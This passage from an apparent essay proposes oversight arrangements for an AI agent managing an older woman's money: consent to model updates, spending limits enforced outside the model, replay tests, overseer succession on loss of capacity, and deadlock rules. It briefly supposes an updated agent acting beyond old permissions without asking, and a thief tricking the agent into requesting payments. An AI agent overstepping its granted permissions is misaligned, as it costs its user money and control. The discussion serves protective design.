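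### Whether a model update should need consent

In December, OpenAI said it had expanded the family of models behind Dots since September, and a dot was now less likely to ask for permission the user had already given. This may spare users some pointless requests, but it also means a dot may interrupt its user less often even though she has not changed her settings. If the new model applies an old permission too broadly, she may find out only after it has acted.

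The case for requiring consent is that Ruth chose the agent for how it behaved. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of an AI agent for planning future medical care, one participant preferred the stability of fixed legal documents and worried about the risks of an agent that kept learning.

But Ruth could not judge a new model from a notice on her phone, and she would probably tap "agree". A provider also has to repair security flaws quickly. If millions of users could refuse every update, some would keep using versions with known weaknesses. The provider could hardly maintain every old model for the few people who preferred it.

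A better rule would let the provider update the model without consent but require Ruth's consent before the agent could do anything new without asking. For this to work, the custodian or the card issuer must enforce her limits outside the model. The card issuer would then still decline a payment of $201, however the new model interpreted a permission.

Rules outside the model cannot control some things, such as the tone of an email. After a major update, the overseer's software could replay last month's 20 over-limit requests to the new version in a simulation and check whether it still asked for approval each time. If the new version failed to ask 5% of the time, a test of 20 requests would have a 64% chance of revealing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a test of 60 would have a 95% chance. A provider could run a much larger test for all its users and publish the results.

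If the simulation revealed a failure, Anna could keep the agent in read-only mode while she and Ruth looked into it. Otherwise, the new version would start work with a lower spending limit for two weeks. The provider should send advance notice of ordinary updates and immediate notice of urgent security fixes. Ruth should avoid updating the agent and the AI overseer on the same day, because that would make it harder to tell which had caused a new problem.

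### The user's last word, lost capacity and deadlock

As long as Ruth is capable, she should be able to overrule any veto, restore any permission and dismiss Anna without giving a reason. Ruth could, for example, buy an expensive coat even if Anna thinks it foolish.

Ruth might accept one delay, because a fraudster could persuade her to dismiss Anna and then send him her savings. She could decide in advance that dismissing Anna, or raising the spending limit above $1,000, will take effect only after 24 hours, and that Helen will hear about it immediately. Ruth would still make the final decision, but Helen would have a day to ask her what had happened.

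The arrangement has to change if Ruth loses capacity. Under American law, ordinary agency generally ends then, so Ruth should have a lawyer connect the overseer's agreement to a durable power of attorney. She may well choose Anna to hold that power. Anna would then give the agent its instructions and, if she remained its overseer, would be checking her own decisions, so Helen should take over as overseer when Anna starts acting under the power of attorney.

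Anna should not be able to trigger this change alone. Ruth could require a doctor's opinion and Helen's agreement. Afterwards, Anna could instruct the agent within its existing limits. Helen could narrow those limits, but widening them would require both Anna and Helen to agree. Neither could remove the other. Ruth could still pause the agent herself.

Some decisions should remain outside the agent's authority. Participants in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* wanted a clinician, relative or other human third party to take part in high-stakes medical decisions. One participant, who had agreed with the agent in four of the test scenarios, still said that an AI must never decide about life support. Ruth's agent could find the document recording her wishes and send it to the hospital, but it should not consent to treatment for her.

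If Anna and Helen disagree, the agent needs a rule to follow until the dispute is settled. Suppose Ruth's care home raises its monthly fee from $6,000 to $6,400. Anna wants to pay, but Helen suspects a billing error and refuses. The agent should pay the undisputed $6,000 on time and hold the other $400. If they have not agreed within seven days, a lawyer whom Ruth named while she was well would cast the deciding vote, for a fixed fee. *Overlaying Governance* describes a suitable form of authority, in which a set number of people from a group must approve an action, in this case two out of three.

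When delay could harm Ruth's health or leave her without a home, the agent should follow the choice that keeps her care going until the lawyer decides. People could still go to court if the lawyer was unavailable or someone accused him of acting improperly.

### Objections to having an overseer

The idea can be paternalistic. Most people of 74 manage their own affairs well, and an overseer could make them ask permission to live as they like. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites research in which older adults wanted control over agents, including the ability to switch them off. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI systems for older people with cognitive impairment, gives an example of the danger. One participant tried to change the time of a reminder, but the system required face recognition from a second person.

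Ruth's arrangement avoids much of this because she chooses it, can end it, and doesn't need anyone else to approve small, reversible decisions. Adults of any age could use it. An agent can also ask for the user's consent before sharing information. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a user of ElliQ, a companion robot, who repeatedly said that she felt unwell. The robot asked her permission before telling her chosen contact, and a hospital then treated her for sepsis.

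The reply is weaker once Ruth has lost capacity, since Anna and Helen can then override what she wants. But the alternative is an agent that obeys instructions she no longer understands. No software setting can prevent a family from pressing a reluctant parent to accept an overseer, so Helen, or the lawyer who drafts the agreement, should ask Ruth about it when her children are not in the room.

Delay is a more ordinary drawback. A cheap flight may sell out while the agent waits for Anna. In the household example, though, 371 of the 400 actions would go ahead at once, and Ruth could approve most of the others herself if she was in a hurry. The delay would matter mainly when she was ill or asleep, or when she had chosen a waiting period as protection against fraud. If she still missed too many bargains, she could raise the limit for shops she used often.

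An overseer also gives criminals another account to attack. If a thief took over Anna's phone, he could read the requests on it, block Ruth's payments, and approve a payment that he had tricked the agent into requesting. But he could not add his own account as an established payee or raise the spending limit, so he would gain less than from Ruth's own login.

Ruth could reduce the remaining risk by requiring both Anna and Helen to approve any first payment above $500, so that someone who stole one of their phones could not approve it alone. They should open requests only in the overseer's app and ignore links in text messages, because a fraudster could easily fake an urgent request from Ruth's agent.

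Finally, each extra layer of oversight has fewer mistakes left to find, so an agent's need for an overseer doesn't imply an endless chain of them. In the example, Anna and the AI catch three of the four monthly mistakes, which saves Ruth $180 if each costs $60. A second team of the same quality would catch at most three-quarters of the one that remains, saving $45 for the same amount of work. If it shared the first team's blind spots, it would save even less.

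Occasional re-checks by a professional would give Ruth most of the remaining benefit. He should look at a random sample of approvals and at every payment to Anna or Helen, because those payments are few and carry the greatest risk of abuse. His report would go to Ruth while she was capable, and afterwards to the lawyer who settles disputes between Anna and Helen.
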